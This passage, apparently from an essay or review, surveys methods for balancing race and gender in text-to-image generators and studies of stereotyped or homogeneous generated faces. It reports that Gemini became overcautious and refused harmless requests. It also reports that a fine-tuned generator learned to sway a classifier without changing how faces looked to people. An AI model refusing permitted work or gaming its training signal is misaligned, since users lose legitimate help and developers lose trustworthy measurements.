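A generator can also learn to make pictures that get the intended label from a classifier but not from a human viewer. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the noise-estimating network instead of the text encoder, the classifier gave some pictures a gender label that did not match how the person looked to the lead author. The network had learned to change details that swayed the classifier, which is one reason they recommend training the text encoder. They only reported the problem for gender, and only one person judged the pictures.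 The same could presumably happen with race, where viewers disagree more.

Other teams have found smaller benefits. *LightFair*, a 2025 paper by Han, Xu and colleagues on a competing method, reports that Shen's method reduced racial bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.54 to 0.20 on the team's own measure, which uses three racial groups. Jiang and colleagues found a drop from 0.38 to 0.22 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, again on a different scale. Both teams were promoting their own methods, but their figures still show a substantial improvement.

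### Groups defined by words

Besides the danger to people with atypical faces, Shen and colleagues warn that a face classifier captures nothing about a group beyond the face. They mention the alternative of relying on what the generator has learned about each group, but doubt that this would be free of stereotypes. Other researchers have tried several versions of this approach.

*Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest method, Fair Diffusion, which leaves the generator unchanged. The software uses a lookup table to recognise a word such as "firefighter" in the prompt. For each picture, it then chooses a direction at random, for example towards "female person" and away from "male person", and steers the noise removal that way. With even odds, about half the pictures should go in each direction, and a user can set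 other odds. The model's associations with a phrase such as "female person" define the group.

Friedrich and colleagues measured the method only on gender, using a FairFace classifier on images of 150 occupations. The median result was within four points of an even split. For ethnicity, they show only a few example images of firefighters. Han and colleagues later found that the method barely reduced racial bias, from 0.54 to 0.50, and slightly increased gender bias. Their prompts differed a little from Friedrich's, which may explain some of the disagreement.

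Runway put ethnicity labels into the prompts behind its training images. In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) combined 57 ethnicities with 170 professions and with different ages, genders, clothes and places. A language model expanded the combinations into about 89,000 detailed prompts, and the image generator SDXL made a picture for each. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL itself on these pictures, without a race classifier, to produce the "diversity finetuned" models.

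The results concern skin tone. BLIP-2, an image-and-text model, classified 81 per cent of the people generated by the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 as light-skinned, 2 per cent as medium and 18 per cent as dark. After fine-tuning on 35,600 pictures balanced by skin tone, the shares were 39, 26 and 34 per cent. Fine-tuning only on dark-skinned people overshot, with 81 per cent classified as dark-skinned. These numbers are rough, because BLIP-2's labels matched the researchers' own on only 63 per cent of a sample of 750 pictures.

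Esposito and colleagues call ethnicity a rough proxy for skin tone and say they do not believe an ethnicity has one proper colour. The disclaimer is sensible, but SDXL generated the pictures for every ethnicity, and by default it made 91 per cent of people light-skinned. If its pictures of any of the 57 groups were stereotyped, fine-tuning would pass the stereotype on. The clothing options in the prompts are worse than anything in Shen's losses. The template offered "work clothes" and "ethnic clothes" as the two choices, so it tied ethnicity to costume by design.

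### Directions inside the model

FairGen also starts from words but turns them into small add-ons to the network, called adapters, with one for each category. For a prompt g, such as "CEO", and a category d, such as "female", Jiang and colleagues ask the frozen model to estimate the noise in the same picture under each description. They train the adapter to produce

ε(x, g) + η(ε(x, d) − ε(x, g))

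where ε is the noise estimate and η sets the strength. The difference in brackets is the direction in which the model's estimate moves when the description changes from the job to the category. At generation time, the software draws a category at random with the target odds and attaches the matching adapter.

Jiang and colleagues describe the process as "self-discovering", but it discovers only the directions, and developers still supply the names of the groups. FairGen needs no reference photographs or classifier for training, but the team evaluated it with a classifier they trained on FairFace, using the four merged classes. FairGen's racial discrepancy on that test was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for the original model and 0.22 for Shen's method.

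"Discrepancy" here is the straight-line distance between the target shares and the classifier's average probabilities. Its scale differs from that of the bias score. With four equal targets, shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent would give a discrepancy of about 0.52, compared with a bias score of 0.30, and the maximum discrepancy is 0.87. Because the measure averages probabilities before comparing them with the targets, a set of faces that each got 25 per cent for every class would score as perfectly fair. Twenty pictures of one ambiguous face would thus score as well as pictures of twenty varied people. The measure doesn't force mixed faces into a class, but it doesn't distinguish them from a balanced set of unmixed ones.

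### Groups defined by pictures

Some categories are hard to put into words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ITI-GEN*, define them with reference pictures, normally 25 per category. They convert the pictures to CLIP embeddings and average them within each category. For any two categories, the difference between the averages gives an image direction, Δ_I. The method then learns a few artificial words to add to the prompt, so that the difference between the two prompts, Δ_P, points the same way:

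L_dir = 1 − cos(Δ_I, Δ_P)

A second loss keeps the new prompts close in meaning to the original. The software generates equal numbers of pictures from each prompt without changing the generator. Learning the words for one attribute takes about five minutes on one graphics card.

ITI-GEN uses the difference between two averages only to set a direction, and does not require a generated face to match either one. So although an average of 25 embeddings somewhat resembles Galton's composite portraits, computing the averages does not make the method typological in Mayr's sense.

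Zhang and colleagues also chose not to use race. They used FairFace's age and gender labels but not its race labels, explaining that racial identities are social concepts, "neither immutable nor biological in nature", and that skin tone varies within them. For skin tone, they used six levels from a collection of computer-generated faces. This shows that developers can use a face dataset without accepting all of its categories.

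Zhang and colleagues noticed that their artificial words sometimes picked up differences between the reference pictures other than the intended trait, such as clothing style. *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"* confirmed most of their claims but found that the method sometimes uses such unwanted attributes as proxies for the intended one. If the reference pictures for darker skin also showed poorer clothes, the generator could learn both together.

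### Methods from 2025 and 2026

LightFair drops the classifier from training but keeps racial groups. Han and colleagues first generate pictures for white, Black and Asian people in each occupation, then average the CLIP embeddings for each group to get what they call its semantic centre. They fine-tune the text encoder until a neutral prompt, such as one for a doctor, is equally similar to all three centres. If s_k is the similarity to the centre of group k and s̄ is the average of these similarities, the main loss is their standard deviation:

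ℓ = √[(1/K) Σ_k (s_k − s̄)²]

The team proves that, under certain assumptions, a model is equally likely to generate each group if the distances are equal. The assumptions evidently hold only roughly, since some bias remained after training. Measured racial bias fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, slightly better than Shen's 0.20, but only from 0.63 to 0.40 on version 2.1.

LightFair illustrates why removing the classifier doesn't necessarily remove typology. Shen's classifier separates groups by boundaries and gives them no centre, whereas LightFair defines each group by a centre taken from the generator's own pictures of, say, a "white receptionist". The loss applies to the neutral prompt, not to individual faces, so it doesn't directly penalise a face for being far from its group's average. But if the generator's pictures of Black doctors show a narrow range of faces, LightFair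 uses no outside evidence that could correct this.

The newest of these methods, *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, October 2026), combines text descriptions with the assignment step that Shen used, without retraining the generator. It compares a sentence describing each group with a neutral sentence such as "a photo of a person", and the difference between the two embeddings gives a direction for the group. While a batch of pictures is still partly noise, an adapter estimates where each finished picture would lie along every direction. An algorithm then assigns groups to fill the quotas while moving each picture as little as it can, and recalculates the assignment at every step.

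On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reduced the racial discrepancy from 0.56 to 0.195, against 0.198 for Shen's method in an earlier comparison under the same protocol. Shen's method did much better on gender (0.05 against 0.20), but its pictures scored considerably worse on a standard measure of image quality. The training signal therefore doesn't seem to require a trained race classifier, at least for adjusting racial shares. A list of groups is harder to do without. A 2026 method described by d'Audiffret and colleagues receives no list. It clusters a generator's pictures for each prompt and evens out the clusters, but users can set targets only for the clusters it happens to find.

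d'Audiffret and colleagues also added a term that rewards less predictable pictures, because steering towards a group tends to collect the results around a few typical images. And they point out that a control that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero.

Other recent work mostly changes where the correction happens. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) steers the noise removal away from regions that the model associates with a biased concept, and tests this on the gender, ethnicity and age of nurses, firefighters and CEOs. *FairImagen* (2025) corrects gender and race bias after training, separately or together, and reports that the two fairness scores sometimes diverge. *FairFlow* (2026) extends debiasing to diffusion transformers, a newer kind of generator.

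### Where classifiers remain

Most of these teams no longer train with a race classifier, but several still need one to find out whether their method worked.

| Method | What defines a group in training | What counts the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | A race classifier trained on FairFace | A separate race classifier, four classes |
| Fair Diffusion (Friedrich and colleagues) | Phrases that steer the generator | A FairFace classifier, for gender only |
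| Diversity finetuning (Esposito and colleagues) | 57 ethnicity words and SDXL's pictures for them | BLIP-2, for skin tone and gender |
| ITI-GEN (Zhang and colleagues) | Reference pictures for each skin tone | A skin-tone estimator |
| FairGen (Jiang and colleagues) | The model's noise estimates for a category name | A race classifier trained on FairFace, four classes |
| LightFair (Han and colleagues) | Average embeddings of generated pictures | A race classifier, three classes |
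| Debias Anything (d'Audiffret and colleagues) | Sentences in an image-and-text embedding | Classifiers including FairFace, four races |

In their survey of earlier methods, d'Audiffret and colleagues list two from 2026 that still depend on a classifier trained for whichever attribute the developer wants to balance. Others use labelled examples to find where the network represents the attribute.

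A classifier used only for evaluation can still influence the pictures, because developers compare scores to choose between versions of a model. Shen and colleagues saved their model every 200 steps and reported the best version. d'Audiffret and colleagues tried a range of strengths for their two steering terms and kept those that worked. They acknowledge that their fairness scores are only as reliable as the classifiers used to calculate them. If a classifier tends to mistake varied or mixed-looking faces for members of the largest class, choosing by score will favour versions that produce fewer such faces.

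## Do generated faces converge on a type?

A classifier influences generated faces indirectly when developers use its scores to choose between versions of a model. Shen and colleagues made this influence more direct by including the classifier's output in the training loss. Their alignment loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to a face's assigned group. If that group is Black, a face with a probability of 0.55 is already classified as Black, but its loss is still 0.60, compared with 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. Training therefore continues to reward changes that make the face easier to classify, even after the label is right.

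### Typical faces and exaggerated ones

It is tempting to conclude that the loss favours the most typical face of each group, but a simple example suggests that it favours something more extreme. Suppose a facial measurement follows a bell curve in two equally common groups, with an average of 40 in group A, 60 in group B, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. The best possible classifier would give these results for faces that should belong to B:

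| Measurement | Position within group B | Probability of B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Well below average, just past the border with A | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 60 | Average | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 73 | Above nine-tenths of the group | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A face measuring 73 has a lower loss than the average member of B because that measurement is even rarer in group A. The loss rewards whatever distinguishes one group from another, which is closer to caricature than to Galton's composites, which blended faces into an average. Real classifiers combine many features, but their confidence also tends to grow with distance from the border.

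The pressure weakens as the face changes. Measured on the classifier's raw score, before it is converted to a probability p, the pressure has strength 1 − p, so it falls from 0.45 at p = 0.55 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. The similarity and realism losses also work against exaggeration, but the similarity loss is weakest on the faces that are meant to change, and the realism loss has little weight.

Faces don't have to look alike to be classified with high confidence, either. A classifier can give 0.99 to both a bearded old man and a young woman, and the alignment loss is as low for a thousand different faces as for one face repeated a thousand times. The argument is a reason to expect fewer ambiguous faces and perhaps less variation, but it doesn't prove that either happens.

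Whether generated faces converge on a type seems to depend heavily on which gender classifier a developer uses. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) ran three gender classifiers on faces that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had generated from prompts with adjectives such as "happy" and "unhappy". InsightFace recognised 85 per cent of "happy" women as women, but only 28.5 per cent of "unhappy" ones. FairFace's classifier recognised at least 91 per cent of women whatever the adjective. A developer who used InsightFace to train a generator to depict more women might well get mostly happy-looking women.

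It is also possible to stop rewarding confidence. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, describe Fair-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the generator makes a batch of N pictures for a prompt and the classifier gives each picture one label per attribute. Leaving out a small constant and a cap on extreme values, the reward for a face in group k starts from

log((N − Nₖ) / Nₖ)

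where Nₖ is the number of pictures in that group. The method then subtracts the average of this quantity over all the groups. In a batch with 12 white, 4 Asian, 2 Black and 1 Indian face, plus 1 in an "others" class, each white face earns −2.2, each Black face 0.4 and the Indian face 1.1. A face that the classifier labels Black earns the same whether its probability is 0.55 or 0.99.

Rewarding racial balance alone raised the fairness score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.52 to 0.59 out of 1, and rewarding balance in gender, age and race together raised it to 0.68. Developers can therefore reduce the skew without rewarding the generator for the classifier's confidence. Some pressure towards clear-cut faces probably remains, because small random changes are less likely to alter the label of a face far from the border between categories. The classifier also learned partly from about 20,000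 portraits made by eight image generators, so it may have picked up their tendencies.

Chen and colleagues chose an entropy-based score partly to penalise "mode collapse", in which a generator keeps producing nearly the same output. However, their score, like Shen's bias score, only measures the balance between groups, so it would miss repetition within a group.

### Sameness in the original models

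Generated faces of the same race can look alike even when no one has tried to make the generator fairer. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) measured this in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) by comparing the embeddings of same-race faces. White faces were the most varied, and Middle Eastern faces, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.61, were the least. In the small sample the researchers inspected, the Middle Eastern men all had beards and brown skin, and the women all seemed to be wearing traditional clothes.

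AlDahoul and colleagues describe the embeddings as coming from their racial classifier, which makes the measure sound more circular than it is. The embeddings came from a network trained to recognise individual people, and a separate program sorted them by race. A more worrying bias would arise if the network had been trained mostly on white faces. It would then share the flaw of the embedding in the FairFace paper and make white faces appear more varied than they are.

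In a November 2026 study, Mucher and colleagues compared the similarity of faces within a group with the similarity between groups, and called the difference the homogeneity gap. Each of the three models generated 15,000 images from prompts naming an occupation, a place or a surname. Faces classified as Black were more alike, most of all in Flux Schnell, where the gap was 0.110.

Using more than one embedding helps interpret the results for other groups. In Imagen 4 Fast, the gap for pictures classified as Asian was 0.106 on the general image embedding but 0.083 on the face embedding. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the figures were 0.088 and 0.065. Mucher and colleagues suggest that the pictures of Asian people shared a style more than facial features. Stable Diffusion's white faces, with a gap of 0.107, were more homogeneous than its Asian faces, so homogeneity is not confined to minorities.

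Darker-skinned faces also resembled one another more than lighter-skinned faces did in all three models. The largest difference was in Imagen, where mean facial similarity was 0.405 for the darkest skin tones and 0.183 for the next band. But Imagen produced only 40 faces in the darkest band, so the 0.405 figure is uncertain. In Flux Schnell, similarity fell more gradually, from 0.342 for the darkest faces to 0.251 for the lightest.

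The prompts may explain some of this. If a model generates Black people mainly when the prompt names Baltimore or Memphis, the Black-classified pictures will come from fewer prompts than the white-classified ones, and pictures from the same prompt tend to look alike. Only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 pictures showed someone classified as Black. A better comparison would match the prompts as well as the groups.

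Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had the widest range of skin tones of the three models, but also the highest average similarity between faces. A developer could therefore achieve a good spread of skin colour while the faces otherwise remained much the same.

A category can also cover fewer people than its name suggests. Doh and colleagues looked at pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium and judged by eye, without measuring, that the prompt word "Asian" produced only faces that looked Chinese, Korean or Japanese, and none from South Asia, Southeast Asia, Central Asia or the Middle East. This is good evidence of the typical-form assumption, at least for that word. It also affects any fairness method that uses the word to define a group, because equal numbers of "Asian" faces would leave out most of the continent.

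These are faults of the released models, which the researchers did not alter. A fairness method might reproduce, reduce or worsen them.

### What retraining changed

AlDahoul and colleagues retrained SDXL in two ways. Both versions rely on racial categories, but they learn from different faces.

To even out the groups, the researchers built SDXL-Inc ("inclusive"). They used SDXL to generate pictures of people in 21 professions, with 12 combinations of race and gender for each profession. They then fine-tuned a separate set of weights on the pictures for each combination. The captions used in fine-tuning mentioned the profession but not the race or gender, so one set of weights learned to draw a Black woman when prompted only for a doctor. For each new picture, the software picks one of the 12 sets at random according to the target distribution.

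SDXL-Inc trains on SDXL's own pictures rather than against a classifier, so the cross-entropy argument doesn't apply to it, but it could pick up stereotypes from those pictures. If nearly every Middle Eastern man in them has a beard, the weights for Middle Eastern men will be trained almost entirely on bearded men. Picking each group with equal probability would then spread the stereotype to more prompts.

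With equal odds, each of the six races should account for about 16.7 per cent of the pictures. When a classifier counted them, two categories did not match that share.

| Profession | Classified as Latino (%) | Classified as Middle Eastern (%) | Together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5.7 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| Accountant | 5.8 | 27.9 | 33.7 |
| Cleaner | 13.8 | 19.4 | 33.1 |
| Fashion model | 14.8 | 16.6 | 31.3 |

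The Latino and Middle Eastern groups together received close to their combined share of one third, which suggests that the classifier took many of the Latino pictures for Middle Eastern ones. For doctors, it seems to have done this with about two-thirds of the Latino pictures. If the researchers had trained with this classifier, the loss would have pushed those faces to look more distinctly Latino. SDXL-Inc left the faces ambiguous, though this made its results less fair by its own measure.

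The confusion was also much more common for doctors than for cleaners. Apparently, either SDXL drew "Latino" differently depending on the job, or the job changed some other feature that affected the classifier, such as facial hair or age. The figures can't distinguish these explanations.

The second version, SDXL-Div ("diversity"), made faces of every race more varied. AlDahoul and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 photographs of real people, with captions that named the race their classifier had assigned. Mean similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latino ones, the two largest improvements. Both measurements used the same embedding on the same group, so a general bias in the embedding towards telling white people apart can't easily explain the change.

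Every caption still named a race, so the variety probably came from the real people in the photographs. Some of the increase may come from the camera angles and lighting of ordinary photographs, which also affect embeddings. The improvement doesn't show what happens when developers balance racial shares, because SDXL-Div wasn't built to do that.

Few studies seem to have measured within-race variation before and after applying a method that balances racial shares. The comparison is difficult because the groups such a method is supposed to increase start out rare. Jiang and colleagues' thousand pictures of workers, for example, included only 30 to 40 Black people. Researchers could generate many more pictures, or ask the original model for Black workers by name, but naming the race may make the faces more stereotyped.

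Evidence about overall variation partly supports the worry. d'Audiffret and colleagues show six faces from a generator trained on celebrity photographs, before and after steering it towards equal numbers of men and women. Before steering, one woman was turning her head and another was looking away from the camera. After steering, three of the six had become men, and all six looked straight ahead from the centre of the picture. When the researchers added a term that rewards diversity, one man turned his head and gained a moustache. These six faces illustrate the effect but don't show how often it happens.

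The figures for race cover 10,000 pictures. FID measures the distance between the generated pictures and a reference set, which here was balanced between groups. Lower scores are better. Gentle steering gave a racial discrepancy of 0.159 and an FID of 54.2. Stronger steering almost eliminated the discrepancy, at 0.008, but the FID rose to 58.2. Adding the diversity term lowered the FID to 52.7 with gentle steering, but only to 58.0 with stronger steering.

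So near-perfect racial balance came with a worse FID score, which the diversity term hardly improved. However, FID combines image quality with variety and covers all races at once, and both scores were still better than the original model's 62.8. The method also steers each image during generation, so it provides only indirect evidence about the effects of retraining a model.

### Making the same face look Hispanic or white

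Researchers can see what a model associates with a race by asking it to change a face and nothing else. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave commercial models from Google and OpenAI 1,002 artificial faces. They asked the models to make each person look Hispanic, Black, white or Asian, and either gay or straight, which made eight requests per face.

They then trained a classifier to tell the "Hispanic" pictures from the "white" ones. It was right 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the two sets came from the same distribution. As a check, they split each set in two and trained classifiers to tell the halves apart. Accuracy was 52 per cent for the white halves and 49 per cent for the Hispanic ones, both close to chance.

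The 99.8 per cent figure is less damning than it sounds, because the prompt asked for a visible difference. A human illustrator given the same request would also produce two sets of pictures that were easy to tell apart. The figure shows that the models followed the prompt consistently enough for a classifier to learn the difference.

High accuracy also doesn't show that all the Hispanic faces looked alike. In Edwards's genetic example, two populations were easy to separate even though most of the variation at each gene lay within them. A classifier could likewise separate the pictures by skin colour or by a combination of small cues, even if the faces varied in every other way. To test for convergence, researchers would need to measure whether the 1,002 people became more alike when the models made them look Hispanic.

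The FairFace classifier usually failed to recognise Latino faces in ordinary photographs, and Mucher and colleagues found that most disagreements over the Hispanic label were about whether a face was Hispanic or white. Many Hispanic people look white to many observers, but almost none of the altered faces were ambiguous to Datta and colleagues' classifier. That classifier had an easier task, since it chose between two groups and FairFace chose among seven. Even so, the models seem to have drawn "Hispanic" faces that don't look white.

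This probably happens whenever someone asks for a face to be recognisably of some group. Training a generator with a loss that rewards a high probability for "Black" is much like asking for such a face in a prompt. Datta and colleagues did not test any fairness methods, but their result suggests what generators do when a racial category has to be visible in every picture.

### Character, crime and good looks

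The explanatory assumption links race to character and ability. Two studies of "algorithmic lookism", software's tendency to favour people for their appearance, test a related idea.

For *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 13,200 front photos of Asian, Black and white men and women. They made 200 images of each group with each of ten adjectives, including "intelligent", "untrustworthy" and "attractive", and another 200 without an adjective. The average embedding of faces with good traits tended to be closer to that of "attractive" faces, and the average for bad traits closer to that of "unattractive" ones. The pattern was clearest for Asian and Black women. Results for white faces were inconsistent, which the researchers connect with the greater visual variety of those faces.

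Their 2026 paper added as many faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and replaced the comparison of averages with one that uses every pair of pictures. For each trait, race and gender, it calculates

L = (average distance to "unattractive" faces) − (average distance to "attractive" faces)

A positive L means the trait is closer to attractiveness. In both models and every group, good traits generally had positive scores and bad traits negative ones. The earlier study had found exceptions for white women, but the later one found a weak effect in the expected direction.

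The racial pattern changed between models. A second measure in the 2026 paper compares how strongly attractive faces correlate with good and bad traits.

| Group | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.084 | 0.052 |
| Black women | 0.053 | 0.061 |
| White women | 0.013 | 0.051 |
| White men | 0.023 | 0.065 |

The link was more than six times as strong for Asian women as for white women in the older model, but almost equal in the newer one. Doh and colleagues cropped the pictures to the face and repeated the analysis with a face-recognition embedding, so clothes and backgrounds can't explain the results. Facial expression might explain them if the model draws both attractive and trustworthy people smiling. Nobody rated the faces for attractiveness, so "attractive" refers only to what the model draws when prompted for attractive people.

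These results are good evidence of physiognomy, since the models depict intelligence and trustworthiness through facial features. They are much weaker evidence that the models link character to race, because every comparison is between people of the same race. Testing for that link requires prompts that specify the trait but not the race.

AlDahoul and colleagues used SDXL to generate 10,000 pictures for each of eight words. The pictures showed mostly white people for "winner", "beautiful" and "intelligent", and mostly Black people for "criminal" and "poor". For "terrorist", the most common race was Middle Eastern, and no one pictured was white. This pattern is a crude form of the explanatory assumption, and it was present before any fairness method was applied.

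SDXL-Inc greatly reduced the differences between races for these words, although none of them had been part of its training. *HoloFair* reports a similar improvement in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training on neutral prompts alone. The model's fairness score rose from 0.37 to 0.56 on the prompts with the worst imbalances, which used words such as "aggressive", "poor" and "successful". The score also covers gender and age, so the gain may not be entirely racial. If the explanatory assumption holds, the evidence favours the interventions.

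But balancing the groups can't remove the idea that criminals have a certain look. Datta and colleagues also asked the commercial models to make people look as if they did or didn't have a criminal record. Their first prompt produced mugshots and police placards, so they forbade these and tried again. A classifier could still tell the two sets apart 77 per cent of the time for Google's model and 86 per cent for OpenAI's. It was much less accurate for Qwen, an open model, at 54 and 61 per cent on two versions of the request.

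A criminal record has no visible appearance, so the prompt's request for a visible difference does not justify changing the face. A model could have declined the request or left the face unchanged, but the two commercial models made consistent changes. A fairness method could spread those changes evenly across every race.

### What the pictures taught viewers

AlDahoul and colleagues also tested whether generated faces change what people believe. They registered their plan in advance and recruited American residents whose first language was English. Participants looked at six pictures, answered questions about each, and then estimated a percentage. Some saw pictures from the original SDXL and others saw more inclusive ones. The researchers varied whether they said the pictures came from AI or from an artist. For comparison, a separate group of 135 people answered each percentage question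 without seeing any pictures.

| Study | Original SDXL pictures | Inclusive pictures | Final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six white chefs, dietitians or journalists | One person of each of six races | What percentage of people in this job are white? |
| 2 | Six male accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Three men and three women | What percentage of people in this job are men? |
| 3 | Six bearded Middle Eastern men | Men with varied facial hair | What percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards? |
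| 4 | Six Middle Eastern women with covered heads | Three with covered heads, three without | What percentage of Middle Eastern women cover their heads? |

In all four studies, participants who saw the inclusive pictures gave estimates further from the stereotype than people who saw no pictures. Those who saw the original SDXL pictures gave estimates closer to it in every study except the first, where the difference was not statistically significant. Whether participants thought the pictures came from AI or an artist made no detectable difference.

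The experiment measured participants' beliefs minutes after they had described the features in question, so it doesn't show that the effect lasts. Some participants may have treated the six pictures as a sample, which would be reasonable if they had little other information. A lower estimate is also not always more accurate, because accuracy depends on the true percentage.

The third and fourth studies come closest to testing the typical-form assumption, since they asked participants how uniform they thought a group was. Participants thought Middle Eastern people were more alike after seeing pictures that all resembled one type, and less alike after seeing varied pictures from SDXL-Div. But beards and headscarves are customs, and participants might change their minds about customs without changing their minds about whether a race has a characteristic face.

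The first study used the kind of pictures that equal racial shares would produce. Participants in the inclusive condition saw one person from each of six races and had to name the perceived race of each. This is uncomfortably close to Blumenbach's five skulls, one for each of his varieties of humanity. At the end, participants were asked only about the share of white people in a job, so we can't tell from their answers whether the exercise made the six races seem more like natural kinds.

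## What happened when companies added diversity to users' prompts?

AlDahoul and colleagues made SDXL's pictures more inclusive by training new weights. A company with a commercial generator can spend less by leaving the image model unchanged and editing the prompts it receives.

Suppose a user asks for "a doctor at work". A simple rule could check that the prompt mentions a person but no race or sex, then add a randomly chosen phrase such as "Black woman". A language model could instead rewrite the whole prompt, perhaps to describe a South Asian woman in her forties reading a chart in a hospital corridor. Either way, the image model draws what the new prompt describes. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that users typically can't turn this step off. Programmers can often see the revised prompt, but people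 using the website can't.

Both procedures revise prompts, but they set the target distribution differently. A rule that picks from a list has explicit shares, like the equal quarters in Shen's loss. A language model given a general instruction to vary people has no fixed list or shares, so the mix depends on what the model tends to write.

### DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

OpenAI announced what was probably an early example in July 2022. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company said it applied a new technique "at the system level" whenever a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving a race or gender. That wording suggests a change outside the image model, but OpenAI did not describe the technique.

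In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI published no percentages. If the figure is a ratio of two percentages, the original one can't have been higher than about 8 per cent, because 12 times 8 per cent is already 96 per cent.

OpenAI was more open about DALL-E 3. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the language model behind ChatGPT wrote the prompts that DALL-E 3 received. In an early trial, the people pictured were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to write more diverse descriptions of people.

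OpenAI compared several ways of adding diversity to prompts on a test of whether the revised prompts behaved as intended. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Tuning ChatGPT's instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewrite by another language model raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, a fairly modest change to ChatGPT's instructions, citing speed and user experience among its reasons.

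OpenAI also published some of its failures. An early version, when asked for a kingdom of tiny potato kings, added two human spectators: "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair" and a young white woman with freckles and straight blonde hair. In another case, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the blurred scenery behind him as well as his face. OpenAI warned that revising a prompt could change its meaning and carry its own biases, and that the resulting mix of people might not match the population of any particular place.

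### Gemini's Vikings

Google began letting users of its Gemini app generate pictures of people in early February 2024. According to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), Gemini outraged many people with its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and its apparent refusal to depict white people. On 22 February, Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024) that Google had paused the feature.

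The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

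"Tuning" could mean instructions, further training or both, so Raghavan's account doesn't establish that Gemini rewrote its users' prompts. In his account, Google had no objection to varying the race of a person walking a dog, but it faulted Gemini for doing the same when the user had specified a race or a historical setting.

It is also odd to blame racial typology for a picture of a Black Viking, because the picture, whatever its other faults, did not tie a way of life to a race.

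### What the companies say now

OpenAI's next generator, released in March 2025, was part of the GPT-4o model rather than a separate system like DALL-E 3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two generators on prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", with faces sorted into FairFace's seven categories.

| Category | DALL-E 3 (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90 | 67 |
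| Black | 0 | 19 |
| East Asian | 7 | 2 |
| Latino | 1 | 5 |
| Middle Eastern | 2 | 5 |
| Indian | 0 | 2 |
| Southeast Asian | 0 | 0 |

The newer model's diversity, as measured by OpenAI's entropy score, rose from 0.13 to 0.36 out of 1. But the combined share of East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people fell from 7 per cent to 4 per cent. The white share also fell, and a larger share of people classified as Black made up most of the difference.

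OpenAI ran DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT for this comparison, so prompt revision was presumably on, though OpenAI may have changed the instructions since 2023. Individuals were still 90 per cent white. They were also 86 per cent male, whereas the early trial had produced mostly women. The trial used real requests and the later test used short generic ones, so a generator's default person seems to depend a good deal on what people ask for.

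OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, which would move the correction from the prompt into the model's weights. It also tested for mistakes like Gemini's by giving its models prompts such as "The founding fathers" and counting how often the people in the images had the expected race or other attributes. DALL-E 3 scored 92 per cent and GPT-4o scored 97 per cent.

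By late 2026, both companies described prompt revision as a way to improve pictures. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, explains that a language model automatically revises prompts "for improved performance" and that developers can read the revised prompt. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a tool that adds detail to prompts for Imagen 3 and 4. The tool is on by default, but developers can turn it off. Neither company mentions diversity in these guides.

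OpenAI has also stopped publishing results like those in the table, at least in two recent system cards. The April *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the September *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) include tests for sexual, violent and hateful pictures but none for racial or gender balance. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since listed a card for Images 2.6.

OpenAI may still be using diversity instructions without documenting them, so the images are better evidence than the documentation. In Balestri's test of neutral prompts, GPT Image 1.5 and a Gemini model produced almost only white people. If either company was still revising prompts to vary race, the revisions had little effect in this test.

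### The cost in historical accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Wan, Wu and colleagues tested whether instructions to diversify the people shown make historical pictures less accurate. They wanted to include Gemini, but Google had paused it, so they used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0.

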